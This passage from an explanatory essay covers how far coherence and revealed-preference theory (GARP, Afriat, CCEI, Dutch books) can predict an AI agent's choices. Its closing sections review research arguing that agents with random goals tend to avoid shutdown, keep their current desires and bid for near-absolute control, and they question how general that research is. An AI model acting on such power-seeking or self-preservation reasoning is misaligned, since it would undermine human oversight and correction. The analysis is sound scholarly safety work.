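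Other philosophers have looked for a rule that depends more on the agent. According to Mamou's *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018), Philip Pettit thinks that people are motivated by the properties of an outcome. An evening at the cinema might attract John because he likes films and put him off because it would disappoint his mother. Pettit would use these properties to decide which outcomes are the same, and relies on everyday psychology to identify the properties. Mamou thinks that a description should already include everything that matters to the agent, and that decision theory does not address whether it does. Filipović replies that the pairings matter to Herb, so his cycle disappears again if the description includes everything he cares about.

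James Dreier proposes asking Maurice about a choice he could never face, between mountaineering and staying at home when staying at home would not be cowardly. His preferences are transitive if he would prefer to stay at home, and intransitive otherwise. This gives transitivity some content, but a forecaster who only watches what Maurice does will never see him violate it.

Forecasters need to know which differences affect an agent's choices, not which ones it ought to care about. Mamou describes a case by the economist Amartya Sen in which a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. If we describe the outcomes only as pieces of fruit, these choices form a cycle. If we know that the guest is being polite, we can predict that they will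 also take the smaller of two pears. That prediction depends on knowledge of manners, which we couldn't have learned from transitivity.

### States and histories

For an agent that acts over time, we also have to decide how much of the past is part of an outcome. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are about hypothetical choices at a single moment, while predictions about AI are about observed behaviour over time. Ngo considers two ways to extend the axioms to such behaviour.

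If an outcome is a complete history of the universe, Shah's construction applies and no behaviour violates the axioms. An outcome can instead be a state, a snapshot of the universe at one instant. Each state s then has a fixed utility u(s), and its value V(s) also includes what the agent can expect afterwards:

V(s) = u(s) + the expected value of the next state, if the agent takes the best action available in s.

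This is a Bellman equation of a kind used in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward. The agent's behaviour is coherent in this sense if there is some u for which it always takes the best action.

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* argues that coherence does have nontrivial implications in simple settings like this one. It begins with a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. If a table of stored results contains 5, 8 and 14 in a row, we know it contains an error without knowing what the table is for. Bellman equations similarly constrain the values of states that can follow one another.

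For example, suppose a delivery robot goes east at a junction when it arrives from the north, and west when it arrives from the south. If a state consists only of the robot's position, and the robot isn't indifferent between going east and going west, no utility function over states fits this behaviour. If the robot maximised such a function, we could predict from seeing it go east after arriving from the north that it would also go east after arriving from the south. We can't make this prediction if utility can depend on the whole route, or if the state includes the robot's battery level, which may differ between the two approaches.

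Ngo gives two main reasons why the restriction to states doesn't rescue the argument. First, the restriction excludes many reasonable goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. A snapshot of the world might not show whether they succeeded, because the records from earlier years may have disappeared. Similarly, a musician who wants to play a whole song wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Second, no theorem requires an agent to care about states rather than histories, and Ngo thinks caring about histories is the better model of people.

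The other reason is that an agent never returns to exactly the same state. The traveller who pays for taxis from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco is older on returning, has new memories and may be sunburnt. If these differences count, the trip isn't a cycle. To call it a cycle, we have to treat two states as the same if they match in the respects people consider important. The axioms don't specify those respects, and an AI could care a great deal about a difference that no person would notice.

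Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and instead use an openly subjective idea of goal-directedness. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions but still stands by the broad argument. Ngo's conclusion seems too pessimistic for narrow tasks. If the delivery robot's position has predicted its turns over hundreds of trips, it is reasonable to describe its states by position alone, although we would have learned this by watching the robot.

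### Simple and lasting goals

We can also restrict the utility function directly. Bales suggests that advanced AI may have fairly simple utility functions, perhaps because they are easier to compute with or because successful agents tend to favour simplicity. This would exclude a function that lists the right twitch for every possible history. But a short description is too weak a test of simplicity. If a short program controls the robot, "utility 1 for doing what this program does" is also short, and it fits the robot perfectly. To exclude it, we have to assume that the utility function is about something other than the agent's own movements.

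Bales also considers broad utility functions, which cover long periods and large areas and are hard to satisfy fully. One example assigns 1 unit of utility to every game of chess the agent wins, with no limit on where, when or how many. An agent with this function could win more games if it survived longer and had more computers, so we might predict that it would try to survive and acquire resources. This prediction would be important as well as informative.

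An agent that cares only about winning one game this afternoon can satisfy the same axioms. It has much less reason to acquire computers, and no reason to survive past the end of the game. The prediction therefore assumes that the agent's goal is broad, and we would need evidence for this beyond the axioms, such as how developers train the system. Bales wonders whether such evidence might tell us more than the expected utility model does, but would keep the model as one of several.

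### Fixing the description before the test

The axioms rule out behaviour only under a fixed description of the options. Suppose a researcher decides before an experiment that an apple is the same outcome at noon and at one o'clock, and that paying a penny shows a strict preference. Bales's agent then violates transitivity, and no utility function over those outcomes fits its choices. The researcher still has to decide whether the agent is inconsistent or the description left out something it cares about, such as the time of day. Repeating the offers at different times could help settle this. If the agent wants bananas at noon every day, the researcher can predict tomorrow's trade by including the time of day in the description.

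## What consistency implies for a finite record of choices

For a fixed list of options, transitivity excludes most of the ways an agent could choose between them. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the agent picks one option from every pair and there are no ties, there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible patterns of choice. Each transitive pattern is a ranking of the options, and n options have only n! rankings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1).

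| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Transitive patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | about 3.6 million |

If an agent chose between each pair of options by tossing a coin, its choices would be transitive 75% of the time with three options, but less than one time in nine million with ten. A researcher who finds that an AI system chooses transitively among ten options has therefore learned that it isn't choosing at random. But this alone doesn't help predict the choice from any particular pair, because half of the 3.6 million possible rankings of ten options place one member of the pair higher and half place the other higher.

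### Filling in a ranking

A forecaster has to observe some of an agent's choices to predict particular others. If the forecaster chooses each comparison in light of the earlier answers, at most 22 comparisons are needed to find the agent's ranking of ten options, and the ranking then predicts the other 23. No method can guarantee this with 21 comparisons, because 21 two-way answers can distinguish only about 2.1 million of the roughly 3.6 million possible rankings. The share of comparisons needed falls as the list grows. For a hundred options, fewer than 600 comparisons are enough to determine the results of all 4,950.

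As with the pizza toppings, it matters which comparisons the forecaster sees. If the forecaster sees only nine and the same option wins them all, they can't predict any of the other 36. Even 44 comparisons may not be enough to predict the last one, because transitivity can't settle the order of two options next to each other in the ranking.

Suppose someone now offers the agent an eleventh option. Transitivity allows it to take any of eleven places in the ranking, so we can't predict whether the agent will choose it over any of the other ten. If we see the agent choose it over the option in fifth place, we can predict that it will also choose it over the five options below that. Four comparisons are always enough to place the new option exactly, but we need at least one to predict anything about it. This is a problem for the forecasts that people most want about AI, because a record of ordinary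 choices may contain nothing like an opportunity to resist being switched off.

### Choices from budgets

Many decisions are about how much of each thing to get. Suppose an AI agent orders tea and coffee for an office. Each week it faces new prices and chooses a quantity of each good, called a bundle. Economists can test whether some utility function could explain a record of these prices and bundles.

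If the agent buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more, it reveals that x is at least as good for it as y. If y would have cost less, it reveals that x is strictly better, because it could have bought y and a little more. Under the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), if a chain of purchases reveals that x is at least as good as y, the agent must never buy y when x would have cost less.

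The second comparison assumes that the agent always wants something more. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that without such a condition, a constant utility function fits any record, just as it fits any movements of the twitching robot. The usual condition is that some arbitrarily small change to any bundle would make it strictly better for the agent.

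The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is the only restriction that utility maximisation then places on a finite record. Write p_t for the prices in week t, x_t for the bundle that the agent buys, and p_t·x for the cost of a bundle x at those prices. Afriat's theorem states that the following are equivalent:

- The record satisfies GARP.
- There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t(p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t) for all weeks s and t.
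- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the record, which means that every purchase is a best choice among the bundles the agent could afford.

The inequalities in the second condition are called the Afriat inequalities. The number u_t is the utility of the bundle bought in week t, and λ_t is the value of an extra dollar in that week. A computer can quickly find numbers that satisfy the inequalities or show that there are none. If they exist, we can write down a utility function that explains the whole record:

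U(x) = the smallest, over all weeks t, of u_t + λ_t(p_t·x − p_t·x_t).

A concave utility function assigns a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much utility as either bundle. The theorem implies that if some utility function that meets the condition on wanting more fits a finite record of this type, a concave one does too, so no such record can refute concavity.

### Varian's set-valued forecasts

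*The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) shows how to forecast from such a record without assuming a formula for the utility function. The forecast is the set of bundles the agent could buy next without violating GARP.

Suppose that the office agent has made two purchases, spending $10 each time:

| Week | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Kilos of tea | Kilos of coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
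| 1 | $1 | $2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 | 6 |

Each bundle would have cost $14 in the other week, so the agent couldn't have afforded it. The purchases reveal no preference between the two bundles, and the record satisfies GARP.

In week 3 both goods cost $1 and the agent has $8 to spend. The budget alone allows it to buy anything from 0 to 8 kilos of tea. If it buys a kilos of tea, it buys 8 − a kilos of coffee. Both earlier bundles now cost exactly $8, so whatever the agent buys will be revealed at least as good as both of them. To avoid a cycle, the new bundle must not have cost less than $10 in either earlier week:

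- At week 1 prices it costs a + 2(8 − a) = 16 − a, which is at least 10 only if a ≤ 6.
- At week 2 prices it costs 2a + (8 − a) = 8 + a, which is at least 10 only if a ≥ 2.

We can therefore predict from two purchases and one axiom that the agent will buy between 2 and 6 kilos of tea, which is half the original range.

The forecast is a range because different Afriat numbers can explain the first two weeks perfectly and still lead to different predictions for week 3. Let λ be 1 in both weeks, let the first bundle have utility 0, and let the second have utility v. The inequalities hold for any v from −4 to 4, and the utility of a kilos of tea and b of coffee is the smaller of a + 2b − 10 and v + 2a + b − 10. With $8 to spend in week 3, these two expressions become 6 − a and v + a − 2. The smaller one is largest when they are equal, at a = 4 − v/2. If the agent likes the two earlier bundles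 equally, v is 0 and it buys 4 kilos of tea. It buys 2 kilos if v is 4, and 6 if v is −4.

More data can narrow the range. Suppose we also know that the agent once bought 5 kilos of tea and 3 of coffee when tea cost $2 and coffee $3. That bundle cost $19 then and would cost $8 now. By the same reasoning, the new bundle must cost at least $19 at the earlier prices, which gives 2a + 3(8 − a) ≥ 19, or a ≤ 5. The forecast becomes 2 to 5 kilos of tea.

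For some other budgets, the first two purchases don't narrow the prediction. If tea costs $1, coffee costs $4 and the agent has $8, it can afford neither earlier bundle, since they cost $14 and $26. Buying something else therefore doesn't show that the agent prefers it to either of them, so no new purchase could complete a cycle. GARP allows anything from 0 to 8 kilos of tea, the same range the budget allows.

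All these forecasts also assume that the agent's preferences don't change from week to week and that a kilo of tea is the same good every week.

### What further assumptions add

Suppose we know that the office has as many tea drinkers as coffee drinkers, and assume that the two goods matter equally to the agent. Then swapping their quantities doesn't change a bundle's value. Suppose also that the agent strictly prefers a mixture of two different, equally good bundles to either of them.

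With both goods at $1 a kilo and $8 to spend, we can now predict that the agent will buy exactly 4 kilos of each. If it bought 5 of tea and 3 of coffee, it would like 3 of tea and 5 of coffee just as much, and would prefer 4 of each, which is halfway between them and costs the same. The same argument rules out every other unequal split.

Neither assumption alone narrows the range of 2 to 6. An agent that prefers mixtures might still like tea much more than coffee, and an agent that values the goods equally might be indifferent between several ways of splitting the $8.

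The new assumptions would give the exact forecast of 4 and 4 at these prices even if we had never seen the agent buy anything. The two purchases could have refuted the assumptions, for example if the agent had bought more coffee than tea in week 1, when coffee was more expensive. The purchases are compatible with the assumptions, but also with a utility function that would lead the agent to buy 2 kilos of tea in week 3. If the goods don't matter equally to the agent, the exact forecast may be wrong while the range is still right.

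We can use the purchases to make an exact forecast for any budget if we also assume a formula for utility with one unknown number in it. For example, the utility of a kilos of tea and b of coffee might be a^r + b^r, with r between 0 and 1. The purchases from the first two weeks then imply that r is about 0.37. If tea costs $1 a kilo, coffee costs $4 and the agent has $8, we would forecast that it buys about 5.5 kilos of tea and 0.6 of coffee.

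But another formula, −2^(−a/4) − 2^(−b/4), fits the same two purchases perfectly. It also treats the goods equally and favours mixtures. An agent with this utility function would spend the same $8 on 8 kilos of tea and no coffee. The forecasts differ by almost two and a half kilos, and we can't determine from the record or the axioms which formula to use.

### How many purchases a forecaster needs

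The choice of formula can still matter however many purchases are recorded. In *Learning from revealed preference*, Beigman and Vohra (2006) assumed that prices and budgets come from an unknown probability distribution, and asked how many purchases a forecaster must see to make reliable forecasts for new budgets from the same distribution. If the agent could have any well-behaved utility function, no finite number guarantees reliable forecasts for every distribution. They also found narrower classes of utility function that a forecaster can learn from a finite record.

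*Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012) distinguishes rationalising past choices from predicting new ones. A utility function built by Afriat's method needs about as much space to write down as the record it explains, so it tends to overfit, following the details of the record too closely to predict well.

Prediction becomes much easier if utility is linear, so that each good has a fixed value per unit, and the agent can buy at most one unit of each good. Such an agent buys the goods with the most value per dollar first. If it buys a full unit of coffee at $4 and no tea at $2, coffee is worth at least twice as much to it as tea. If it later buys a full unit of tea at $2 and no coffee at $6, coffee is worth at most three times as much. We can then predict that it will buy coffee first whenever coffee costs less than twice as much as tea, and tea first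 whenever coffee costs more than three times as much.

Their method keeps bounds like these for every pair of goods. For n goods and a chance of error δ, the number of purchases it needs is at most a constant times

n² ln(n²/δ)/δ.

For ten goods and an error of 10%, the expression comes to about 6,900 purchases. Their budgets have to come from the same distribution as the budgets in the forecast, so the guarantee wouldn't cover an AI agent observed only with small budgets and then given a large one.

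Linear utility is also a strong assumption. An agent with linear utility that can buy as much of each good as its budget allows would spend everything on one good, unless both gave exactly the same value per dollar. The office agent bought some of each good in both weeks, which under linear utility would require coffee to be worth twice as much as tea in week 1 and half as much in week 2. These two purchases therefore rule out linear utility for that agent, although they satisfy GARP.

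Beigman and Vohra's negative result concerns the worst case. If new budgets resemble old ones, Varian's ranges may become narrow enough to be useful, as the range for tea did after a third purchase. But a forecaster who wants a general guarantee still needs some reason to restrict the utility function.

### Records that violate GARP

A record of choices either passes or fails GARP, and one careless purchase can make it fail. Varian's method then gives no forecast, because no later purchase can remove a cycle from the record. Varian argued in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* that it is often more useful to measure how close an agent comes to maximising utility.

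The usual measure of consistency is Afriat's Critical Cost Efficiency Index, or CCEI. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique 2021) gives an example, rescaled here to tea and coffee. When tea costs $1 a kilo and coffee $2, an agent spends $20 on 4 kilos of tea and 8 of coffee. When the prices are reversed, it spends $20 on 10 kilos of tea. The second bundle would have cost only $10 at the first prices, and the first bundle only $16 at the second prices. Each choice therefore reveals a strict preference for the chosen bundle over the other, so the record violates GARP.

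To calculate the CCEI, we count a bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent. If e is just below 0.8, the limit is slightly less than $16, so the first bundle no longer counts as affordable the second time and the cycle disappears. The CCEI is the highest value that e can approach while the record stays free of cycles, which is 0.8 in this case. A record that satisfies GARP has a CCEI of 1. As Andrews notes, a record that violates GARP can also have a CCEI of 1 if a bundle in the cycle cost exactly as much as the agent spent.

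Researchers often interpret a CCEI of 0.8 as meaning that the agent wasted 20% of its money. Echenique objects that waste requires some goal that the agent could have reached more cheaply, and no utility function fits these choices. The 20% also isn't the amount the agent could have saved on the same two bundles. Buying each bundle at the other week's prices would have cost $26 instead of $40, a saving of 35%.

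Polisson and Quah (2024) defend the index in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* by interpreting it as cost efficiency. On this reading, a CCEI of 0.8 means that, for some utility function, the agent could never have done better while spending 20% less. Echenique accepts this wording but doubts that the index can rank agents by how rational they are.

In one of Echenique's examples, Alice and Bob each have two sets of tastes. Alice follows the first set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates between the two. Both have a CCEI of 0.8. If we predicted every purchase from the first set of tastes, we would be right nine times out of ten for Alice and half the time for Bob. The CCEI therefore doesn't measure how well we can predict an agent.

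A forecaster could relax Varian's method in the same way, by allowing any purchase that creates no cycle at the lower value of e. This can make the forecast much less precise. Suppose the agent with a CCEI of 0.8 has $12 and both goods cost $1. Only bundles that cost less than 80% of its budget, or $9.60, count as affordable alternatives. Its earlier bundles cost $12 and $10 at these prices, so neither counts. No new purchase can therefore complete a cycle, and the relaxed forecast allows anything from 0 to 12 kilos of tea.

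*GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) uses GARP to generate training data, because only 20 of the 154 people in its dataset satisfied the axiom exactly. It simulates 50,000 shoppers by drawing purchases at random and keeping those that create no cycle, then trains Chronos-2, a general forecasting model from Amazon, on the simulated records. Given a real person's first 35 choices, the trained model predicted the next one with 31% less error than the original model, and the next fifteen with 17–18% less. Consistency can therefore help predict agents that are only roughly consistent, although part of the improvement may come from learning how a fixed budget ties quantities to prices. The model still needed the 35 choices to infer each person's tastes, because the simulated shoppers' tastes varied widely.

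### Tests for beliefs and for choices under uncertainty

A similar test applies to an agent's probabilities. Suppose an AI agent gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5, and will bet at those odds. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it spends $1.10 and gets back exactly $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that someone can make a Dutch book against a list of probabilities if and only if the list violates the laws of probability.

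Here too, the forecast is often a range. If the agent gives rain a probability of 0.6 and strong wind 0.7, consistency requires it to give a probability between 0.3 and 0.6 to both happening together. To predict a single number, we would need to know how the agent thinks rain and wind are related. The test also doesn't show whether any of the probabilities are accurate.

An agent could pass both tests and still fail to combine its beliefs and preferences. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) gives a test for subjective expected utility, in which the agent maximises expected utility using its own fixed probabilities. The test assumes that the agent is risk-averse, so an extra dollar is never worth more to it when it is richer.

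Suppose an agent can buy tickets that pay $10 if it rains and tickets that pay $10 if it stays dry. When rain tickets cost $1 and dry tickets cost $2, it buys 2 rain tickets and 4 dry ones. Later, with the prices reversed and more money to spend, it buys 8 rain tickets and 6 dry ones. These choices satisfy GARP because the agent couldn't have afforded the second bundle the first time. But a risk-averse agent buys more of the ticket that costs twice as much only if it considers that ticket at least twice as likely to pay out. The first purchase therefore requires dry weather to be at least twice as likely as rain, and the second requires rain to be at least twice as likely as dry weather, so no fixed probabilities fit both.

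Echenique and Saito's axiom, the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility, generalises this argument. It compares larger payments with smaller ones, chosen so that each state of the world and each purchase appears equally often on both sides. The unknown probabilities then cancel out, and the product of the price ratios must not exceed 1. In the example, the product is 2 × 2 = 4, so the purchases violate the axiom. Echenique and Saito prove that a record satisfies the axiom if and only if some probabilities and some risk-averse utility function explain it. They also show that a weaker theory, in which the value of money can depend on the weather, can explain this agent's purchases.

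To apply the test to the earlier purchases of 6 and 2, then 2 and 6, we treat tea as rain tickets and coffee as dry tickets. The product is now 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the record passes. If each ticket costs $1 and there is $8 to spend, the stronger theory still allows every choice from 2 to 6 rain tickets.

The forecast becomes exact if we add that the utility function u is smooth and that an extra dollar is always worth strictly less to a richer agent. Let m be the probability of rain divided by the probability of dry weather, and let u′(k) be the value of a little more money to an agent with k winning tickets. At a best choice, the agent gets the same expected value from the last dollar it spends on each kind of ticket. The two purchases therefore give

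m·u′(6)/u′(2) = 1/2 and m·u′(2)/u′(6) = 2.

Multiplying the equations gives m² = 1, so the agent must think that rain and dry weather are equally likely, and at equal prices it will buy 4 tickets of each kind. When the goods were tea and coffee, we had to assume that they mattered equally. Here we can infer the equal probabilities from the two purchases, but only because we assumed that the agent's utility function is smooth and the same in both kinds of weather.

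## What can be predicted when an agent's goals are unknown

A forecaster who has never seen an agent choose anything might still predict some of its actions, if those actions help with almost any goal. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi and one that wants to count grains of sand will both get further if nobody switches them off. This idea, called instrumental convergence, goes back to Omohundro's argument that advanced AI would have drives towards self-preservation and acquiring resources. Nick Bostrom (2012), quoted in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), defines a convergent instrumental goal as one that, if achieved, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so that many intelligent agents will probably pursue it. He lists survival, keeping one's current goals, cognitive enhancement,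 better technology and resources.

Bostrom also thinks that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so we can't infer what an AI wants from how capable it is. Instrumental convergence is an attempt to predict its behaviour anyway, from its rationality alone.

Shah's twitching robot has no use for extra resources, so the claim can't be true of every goal. To say it is true of most goals, we need a way to count or weight them. The usual method is to draw the agent's utility function at random.

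### Two small cases

Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left branch leads to outcome A, and the right branch leads to a further choice between B and C. We know that the agent maximises utility but not what it likes, so we draw the three utilities independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome has a 1/3 chance of being the best. The agent goes left only if A is the best, so it goes right with probability 2/3. If the right branch offers a choice among n outcomes, the agent goes right with probability n/(n + 1).

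Now suppose that B and C are near duplicates, such as the same payment arriving on a Monday or a Tuesday. An agent will probably like both about equally, so we are in effect drawing only two utilities, and it goes right half the time. There are also cases in between. If the three utilities are normally distributed with the same mean and spread, and those of B and C have correlation r, the probability of going right is

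3/4 − arcsin((1 + r)/2)/(2π).

This is 67% if r is 0, 62% if r is 0.5 and 55% if r is 0.9. We therefore need to know which outcomes the agent treats as different to make the forecast, and we can't learn that from the axioms.

In the second case, we offer the agent A, B or a fair coin toss between them. The toss is worth ½u(A) + ½u(B), which can't exceed the larger of u(A) and u(B), so the agent never strictly prefers it to both A and B. This holds for every utility function over A and B, so we don't need to draw one at random. But it assumes that the agent cares only about whether it ends up with A or B. An agent that enjoys suspense might prefer the toss.

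### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) developed the fork into a general theory. Its agent moves between a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and receives a reward that depends only on the state. The agent behaves optimally, meaning that it maximises its total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for a patient agent.

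They define the power of a state s as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over a range of possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward that the agent can expect when starting in s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. If we draw each state's reward uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay in a state or move to one other state and stay there, the first state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

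Their theorems don't depend on that uniform distribution, because they count rearrangements. Reassigning a reward function's rewards to the states in every possible way produces a family of reward functions. A claim is true of "most" reward functions if, in every such family, it holds for at least as many members as its opposite does. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a simple example based on Pac-Man. The player can die at once, or can survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Survival is best in four of them, because death gets the 10 in only two.

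Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the part reached by the first action contains an exact copy of everything the agent could do after the second. Turner and colleagues prove that the first action is then optimal for most reward functions and usually leads to at least as much power. This is true for any discount rate, but real environments rarely contain such copies.

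Another of their theorems applies more widely, because only the states where the agent can settle have to match, but it assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent tends to settle in the larger of two sets of states. Since shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, most reward functions make avoiding shutdown optimal.

The forecast about shutdown depends on how patient the agent is. If the discount factor γ is 0, the agent considers only the next state, and with independent, identically distributed rewards each branch of a fork is equally likely to be best, whatever lies further along it. Patience is part of what an agent wants, so the forecast already assumes something about its goals.

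Turner and Tadepalli extend the theory to agents that don't behave optimally. They call an agent retargetable if, for every parameter setting that leads it to choose A, we can rearrange the setting in n ways that lead it to choose B, without ever producing the same rearranged setting twice. At least n times as many settings then lead to B as to A. One of their example agents ignores its goals and picks its final state at random. In the Pac-Man example, this agent also survives two times in three. The prediction therefore comes from the number of outcomes on each side, and it applies even to an agent with no rationality.

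Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to produce more retargetable agents. In Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult Atari game, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can train it to go elsewhere. Go-Explore, which explores much better, can learn to reach many parts of the level. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that sufficiently good training methods will produce agents that seek power in the real world for most settings of the reward.

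In the same game, the forecast depends on what we permute. Suppose that at the start the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump, and will die unless it goes down. If rewards attach to these five actions, at least four times as many rearrangements favour one of the other actions as favour going down. If rewards attach to the states the player can reach, most reward functions favour going down. To choose between these opposite forecasts, we need to know whether the agent's goals concern its actions or their results.

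### Three biases

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests Bostrom's list by drawing an agent's desires at random. The draws are independent, and each outcome has the same expected utility, with values above and below it equally likely. An outcome includes the agent's choice, so the agent may care about the choice itself. In a one-off decision between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one gives it a fortune and the other nothing.

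With three or more options, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, if its utilities are drawn from a normal distribution. A gamble's expected utility is an average of several draws, which varies less than a single draw, so the gamble is less often the best option and also less often the worst. In the coin toss example, getting A after a toss now counts as a different outcome from choosing A outright. If we draw all four utilities independently, the toss is best about 30% of the time, and A and B are each best about 35% of the time.

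In Gallow's illustration, the agent chooses among three options with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow also proves that an agent with n options chooses each one with a probability of at least 1/2^(n − 1), however much that option leaves to chance. For three options this minimum is 25%, which isn't far below the 33% we would expect with no bias.

These figures treat near duplicates as unrelated outcomes. Most agents probably care much more about getting A than about how they get it. The closer the two versions of A are in utility, and the two versions of B, the less often the toss is the best option. If the two versions of each have equal utility, the agent never strictly prefers the toss.

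Gallow's second bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent sees one prize a day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If the agent knows what all ten prizes are, it takes the first only if that is its favourite, so it waits with 90% probability. This bias can be large, but it isn't a bias towards survival. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a 1 in 6 chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent that commits to a whole plan in advance will probably play, other things being equal, because many more plans begin with playing than with the safe option.

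The third bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and later choose between A and B, or change them so that it will certainly choose A. If it can also care about whether it changed, there are three outcomes, and only one involves changing. If the strengths of its desires for these outcomes are drawn independently from one distribution, the agent keeps its desires 2 times in 3, as at the fork. Other decisions could give a different answer, but Gallow thinks the same reasoning will apply to many of them.

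Gallow finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. Enhancement may even leave more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is smarter. Besides, an option can be more likely than the others and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but we still wouldn't predict 500,000,000.

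Gallow's result for two options concerns a one-off decision, so it is less damaging to Bostrom than it looks. People usually want a fortune in order to spend it, and an agent that can spend one has further choices to make. The bias towards later choices may then apply, depending on what the money can buy and what the agent gives up to get it.

### Ranking positions by power

Tarsney makes weaker assumptions than Gallow about how we draw the agent's utility function, and doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent. The assumptions are that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is, that no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and that the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others. Tarsney also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility over a finite set of at least three outcomes.

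Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose we rank the positions an agent could be in, and let a random agent choose between two of them. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher one with probability 1. Each requirement must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions above.

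An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. There are four ways to make this precise:

| A position gives more power than another if | Convergence |
|---|---|
| it offers every lottery the other offers, and more | Strict |
| the other's lotteries all lie strictly inside its range, so the agent can shift the probabilities a little in any direction | Absolute |
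| it offers every lottery the other offers, and more, once we swap the labels of some outcomes | Weak |
| the other's lotteries all lie strictly inside its range, once we swap the labels of some outcomes | Strict |

Survival roughly fits the first definition, since an agent that survives could do nothing and get much the same result as if it had died. Free information does too, because the agent can ignore it. Money and computing power may fit the second definition if they help with every goal. But most real actions close off some possibilities while opening others, so Tarsney expects the first two definitions to apply rarely, if ever, to real choices.

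The definitions that allow relabelling cover more cases, but many pairs of positions still remain unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can be convergent. To see why, suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the agent can have either a veto or a boost. With the veto, it rules out one outcome and the other three become equally likely. With the boost, it raises one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and the others get 1/6 each. The expected utilities for two kinds of agent are:

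| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Hates one outcome (utilities 1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Wants one outcome (utilities 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Agents that hate one outcome all choose the veto, and agents that want one outcome all choose the boost, even if we have no idea which outcome it is. Whichever option we say gives more power, our forecast will be wrong for one of these two kinds of agent. A distribution over only one kind doesn't quite meet Tarsney's conditions, because it rules out all other utility functions, but distributions that do meet them can come as close to it as we like.

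The agent prefers the veto if the middle two of the four utilities add up to more than the highest and lowest. If we draw the utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens exactly half the time, so even a precise assumption about the distribution predicts the agent's preference no better than a guess.

### When near-absolute power is attainable

Tarsney argues that prediction becomes easier if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser could be in a better position, whatever it wants. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive.

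Suppose the four outcomes are equally likely if the agent does nothing. It can instead bid for control, which lets it choose the outcome with probability p and otherwise leads to its worst outcome. If its worst outcome has utility 0 and its best has utility 1, the expected utility of bidding is p and that of doing nothing is the average of the four utilities. An agent that wants only one outcome bids if p is above 1/4. An agent that hates only one outcome bids if p is above 3/4. For every other utility function, apart from complete indifference, the threshold is between these two. Unless the agent is completely indifferent, we can therefore predict a bid if p is above 3/4 and no bid if p is below 1/4, without knowing which outcomes it prefers.

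With a hundred outcomes instead of four, the thresholds range from 1% to 99%. We can then make a prediction that holds for every possible goal only when success or failure is nearly certain. Between those extremes, we have to know how satisfied the agent is with what it can already expect.

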